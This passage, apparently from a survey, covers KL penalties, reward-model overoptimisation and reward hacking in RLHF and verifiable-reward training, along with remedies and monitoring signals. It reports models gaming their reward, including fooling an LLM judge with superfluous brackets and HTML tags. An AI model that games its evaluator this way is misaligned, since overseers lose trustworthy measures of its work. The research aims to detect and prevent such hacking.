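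The log ratio for a single reply can be negative, even though the KL divergence never is. Averaging the log ratio over many replies sampled from the policy gives an unbiased estimate of the divergence, but the estimate can be noisy. In 2020 John Schulman described an alternative that adds p0/p − 1 to each log ratio. The added term averages zero under the policy, and the sum is never negative for any reply. For the reply above, the sum is 0.41 + 0.67 − 1, or about 0.07 using unrounded values.

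A reported divergence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was computed. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots true reward against saved KL values, some of which are negative. The record of how these values were processed was incomplete, and the paper fits no KL law to them.

Dymetman traces the objective to the linearly solvable control problems described in the previous section. Natasha Jaques and colleagues used it in 2017 to fine-tune networks that generated melodies and molecules. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019, and in 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts.

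### The overoptimisation curve

The foundational measurement of where optimisation starts to do damage is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). This measurement requires the true reward at many points during training, and human judgements are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on its labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

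Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let R be the gain in gold reward. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The fitted constants α and β describe how fast the gold reward rises at first and how fast the gain fades. (This β is not the penalty weight.) Under the best-of-n formula, the reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, the reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Beyond that point the model is worse than before training. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

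Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This matters because they found the formulas by trying many shapes, which would normally be a reason for caution.

Larger proxies gave better gold scores, and the constants changed smoothly enough with proxy size to make the peak predictable. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

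The KL divergence at which the gold reward peaks depends heavily on the method. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold reward and to damage it. A policy can drift in ways that add divergence without affecting the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. A KL budget that works for one training method is therefore a poor guide for another.

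### Better results or an earlier stop

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all their reinforcement-learning runs. In a separate experiment, they varied the penalty weight and found that the gold reward at any given divergence stayed the same. A larger weight only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would.

The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, as the theory of the tilted distribution predicts. The gold reward at that divergence did not rise, so the gap between the two widened.

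Stopping early is still useful, because nobody can see the true reward in real training. A penalty makes the policy settle at a point that depends on λ, so nobody has to decide when to stop. But on this evidence, a developer who measures the divergence and stops at a chosen value would do just as well.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, which slows drift from the starting model even without a KL penalty. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, but they did not know why.

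### Later measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that overoptimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. When success was measured by GPT-4's judgements, the formula for the reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the budget should depend on the amount of human data. In their model, each possible reply has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all replies suit any given prompt. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and the KL budget is K, no policy can gain more than

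σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K is the Gaussian rule from earlier. The other part comes from counting the replies in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about other replies, so the policy can do no better than pick the best suitable reply in the data. The best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

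With p = 1, the data limit is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the possible gain by only 37%. The matching KL budget rises from 7.1 to 13.3 nats, or about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in data.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold reward depends on M, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They used best-of-n sampling, with up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 prompts. For the smallest proxy, the predicted form, √log M, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, while M explained 57.1%. Log M explained 99.0%, so it is hard to distinguish from the predicted form. For the two larger proxies, the predicted form fit significantly better than log M. Reweighting the sampled replies by the tilted-distribution formula gave similar results.

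These tests did not involve training any policies, and the theory explains only part of the curve. The bound levels off once the data run out, which explains why further divergence stops helping but not why it does damage. The assumption of independent rewards is also strong, since a real reward model learns something about replies that nobody compared.

More recent work challenges the finding that the gold reward depends only on the divergence. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, again with a larger reward model as the gold standard. In some runs they periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy. For a model with 1 billion parameters, these reference resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to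 78.1%, and no fixed penalty weight could match them. Resets made no real difference for one of the other three models.

In theory, resets should only weaken the penalty. If the policy reached the exact optimum before every reset, i rounds would give the tilted distribution for λ/i. In practice, lowering λ did not have the same effect, so the path that training takes must matter too. Ackermann and colleagues found that continued training between resets moved the policy to regions where small changes in its parameters had less effect on the reward and where the proxy was more accurate.

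### Why training on checked answers dropped the penalty

In 2024 Cohen and colleagues described every leading language model as trained with a KL penalty. Developers have since differed over using one, especially for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for such tasks in 2025, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilise training. In *Listwise Policy Optimization*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set the penalty's weight to zero, following other recent work.

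Dymetman summarises the main argument for dropping the penalty as being that it is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. A model that learns to reason at length has to write texts that the reference model would hardly ever produce. Reliable checkers also need less protection than reward models, and dropping the penalty avoids running a second model.

Ackermann and colleagues' experiments show how much this argument depends on the checker. They trained small models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. In one version a fixed rule compared the model's answer with the correct one. In the other, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters saw the correct answer and graded the reply from 1 to 5. The table gives the true accuracy on test problems:

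| Source of reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Fixed rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the fixed rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and barely affected the larger one's. With the judge, the larger model lost nearly all its ability without the penalty. Models learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and new HTML tags. These results therefore support dropping the penalty when the checker is a reliable rule, but not when it is a judge that a model can fool.

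Methods without a reference model usually still limit each update, as PPO does, but such a limit does not add up to a limit on the whole run. Qu and colleagues analyse a policy that repeatedly makes the best possible update at a price of τ per nat of divergence from its current version. After t updates its distribution is proportional to

p0 × exp(tR/τ),

where R is now the reward. This is the tilted distribution with λ = τ/t. A hundred updates at τ = 10 have the same result as one penalty of 0.1 against the original model, and with further updates the policy approaches a pure maximiser. Limiting the updates slows the drift but does not bound it.

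### Loss of diversity

The strongest argument for keeping the penalty in this kind of training is that it helps preserve variety in the model's answers. Pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Dymetman cites several studies in which training on checked answers raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for large k, sometimes to below its level before training.

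Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of its attempts and another in 5%. Its average pass@1 is 27.5%, and its average pass@100 is 99.7%. If training makes it always solve the first problem and never the second, both figures become 50%, so the model does better on a single attempt but worse when someone can sample a hundred attempts and check them.

This loss comes from real training, not from the exact penalised solution, which never lowers the chance of an accepted answer on any problem and preserves the accepted answers' relative odds. Without a penalty, nothing in training rewards variety, and training with a very small penalty can still favour a few answers, as the five-output example showed. Lowering λ towards zero is therefore not a safe way to aim for the filter.

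Dymetman suggests reversing the order of the divergence, so that training minimises KL(filter‖policy). This is finite for any language model that gives every text some probability, and it becomes large if the policy gives very little probability to any of the accepted answers. Qu and colleagues use the same order in one version of their method, applied to the group of answers sampled for each problem. They report higher pass@1 and pass@k than standard methods, without a reference penalty. If this result holds at larger scale, preserving diversity will not be enough reason to keep the reference model.

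Training without a penalty can also neglect hard problems. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a model this way on a harder mathematics collection, its accuracy on the hardest group of questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Over the same period, its accuracy on the easiest group rose from 87.0% to 87.9%.

### Accepted errors and shared parameters

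When a checker accepts some wrong answers, the exact penalised solution keeps the wrong share of accepted answers to each problem the same as in the baseline. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested whether real training also keeps this share constant. Their main runs had no KL term, so they measure how far ordinary training departs from the exact solution but do not test the penalty itself.

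The task was small enough to compute every probability exactly. A network with about 100,000 parameters learned to multiply pairs of digits from 2 to 9, which gives 64 problems, each with 100 possible answers from 00 to 99. The checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. Li and colleagues kept the number of accepted errors fixed and varied how many problems shared the same error.

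| | Share of errors among accepted answers | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.128 | 44.1% |
| Each problem has its own accepted error | 0.025 ± 0.005 | 97.4% |
| All problems have the same accepted error | 0.160 ± 0.050 | 84.0% |

The shift happens because all the problems share the network's parameters. Suppose the checker accepts the wrong answer "37" for one problem and rejects it for the other 63. Rewarding "37" on the one problem makes it slightly more likely on all of them, but each time the model writes it on another problem, training makes it less likely again. If the checker accepts "37" for all 64 problems, nothing pushes it back down. To check this explanation, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network. The final share of errors no longer depended on how many problems had the same accepted error.

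The fall to 0.025 is clear, but the rise to 0.160 depends on one run. The 0.160 is an average of ten runs that ended between 0.02 and 0.56, and without the highest run it would be about 0.11, below the starting value. Runs with three times the learning rate give better evidence for amplification, because the share rose in all ten, by an average of 0.60. In a version that learned from sampled answers, as language models do, the share rose by 0.66. At still higher learning rates, training amplified even the errors that were accepted on only one problem.

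Li and colleagues then added a KL penalty to the case in which each problem had its own error. At a weight of 0.3, the share of errors returned to its starting value, as the theory predicts, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. Part of this drop occurred because the exact solution at that weight also leaves some probability on rejected answers. But the penalty also restored errors that training would otherwise have removed. Holding a model to its original mix of accepted answers helps only if that mix is better than the one training would reach.

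Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to the checker that removed equally many accepted errors. One removed an error that all the problems shared, and the other removed errors specific to single problems. Removing the shared error gave an accuracy 8 points higher than the other repair at the standard learning rate and 38 points higher at the faster one.

These results all come from a tiny network with errors planted in advance. Nobody has yet measured how widely a real language model's accepted errors are shared across problems.

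### Rival remedies

Several newer methods try to correct the proxy, or steer training to places where the proxy is accurate, instead of penalising every departure from the baseline.

The cautious reward model in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* learns to give low scores to the best-scoring of 64 sampled replies, while still predicting the human choices in its data. The results for summaries, judged against human-written ones, were:

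| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The model won 25.6% of comparisons before this training, so training it with the ordinary reward model and no penalty made it much worse. On summaries, the pessimistic reward model without a penalty did no better than the usual combination of an ordinary reward model and a penalty, as the 0.6-point difference is negligible. The new finding is that it did as well at a KL divergence of 114 nats, which a tight KL limit would have ruled out. On film reviews, where the true score was known, it reached 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for an ordinary reward model with a penalty.

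Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularisation, which penalises the squared length of the reward's gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. When the gradient is long, a small change in the parameters can change the reward a lot. They argue that exploits tend to sit on sharp peaks in the reward, because two similar replies rarely differ greatly in true quality. To compute the penalty, the program takes a small step along the gradient, measures the gradient again and compares the two gradients.

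On GSM8K, the method beat both the KL penalty and no penalty in all four settings. The smaller model reached 41.0% with the judge and 56.2% with the fixed rule, while the larger one reached 67.8% and 75.7%. On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model won 59.2% of comparisons with the method, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. The extra computation took little time compared with generating replies. However, the theory behind the method assumes continuous actions, which text does not have, and Ackermann and colleagues concede that the method could favour a wrong answer if the proxy's error is broad and flat.

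A third approach keeps the KL penalty but applies it selectively. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that generate images. It compares each image's rank under the proxy with its average rank under two other reward models, and penalises only images that the proxy ranks much higher. An image that beats 95% of its batch on the proxy but only 40% and 50% on the other two models has an uncertainty score of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. Penalising about 10% of the images was enough to prevent reward hacking in the paper's experiments. The check fails if all three models overrate the same image, and the method was tested on image generation rather than text.

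If a flaw in the reward is known, removing it is more direct than relying on a KL penalty. *ODIN* deals with reward models that favour long replies. A larger KL weight stopped replies from growing too long, but it also kept the policy close to its starting point and lowered its win score. *ODIN* instead trains the reward model to produce separate scores for length and quality, and discards the length score before reinforcement learning. Policies trained this way had higher win scores at the same reply length.

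These comparisons come from the methods' own developers and use language models with at most a few billion parameters. They measure average quality, and none tests for a rare and severe harm. None of the methods that drop the KL penalty replaces the upper limit it puts on the probability of a disaster.

### Signs to watch during training

The result by Moya and colleagues on what a checker's verdicts can reveal also limits monitoring. Even a record that includes the policy's parameters and gradients cannot show whether the checker is accepting any wrong answers, so a warning sign in the record always relies on an assumption about what reward hacking looks like. Several such assumptions have some evidence behind them:

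- **Divergence from the original model.** This is worth recording even when there is no penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward peaked at a consistent divergence within one training method, so earlier runs can show where to expect trouble. Comparisons between methods, or between different ways of estimating the divergence, are unreliable.
- **Reply length.** Policies tend to write longer replies when they exploit a reward model, so *ODIN* compares win scores only at equal length.
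- **Gradient size.** In Ackermann and colleagues' runs with a language-model judge, the gradient grew as true accuracy collapsed. A broad, flat error in the judge would not produce this sign.
- **Pass@k and accuracy on hard problems.** A fall in either while pass@1 rises suggests that the model is narrowing its repertoire.

A stronger check is to score a sample of replies with a judge that was not used in training. If the proxy reward keeps rising while the independent score levels off or falls, the policy has probably passed its peak. This works only if the judge does not share the proxy's flaws, which is hard to ensure when both learned from similar data.

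Finding errors among accepted answers requires examining those answers directly. If 2% of them are wrong, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error. If 0.1% are wrong, the sample needs to be about 3,000 for the same chance. Li and colleagues' results suggest looking first for wrong answers that the model already gives to many different problems. The share of errors should also be calculated for each problem and then averaged. In their experiment, the pooled share would have risen by 0.057 even under the ideal solution, because training raises acceptance most on the problems where it was lowest, and those problems had more errors.
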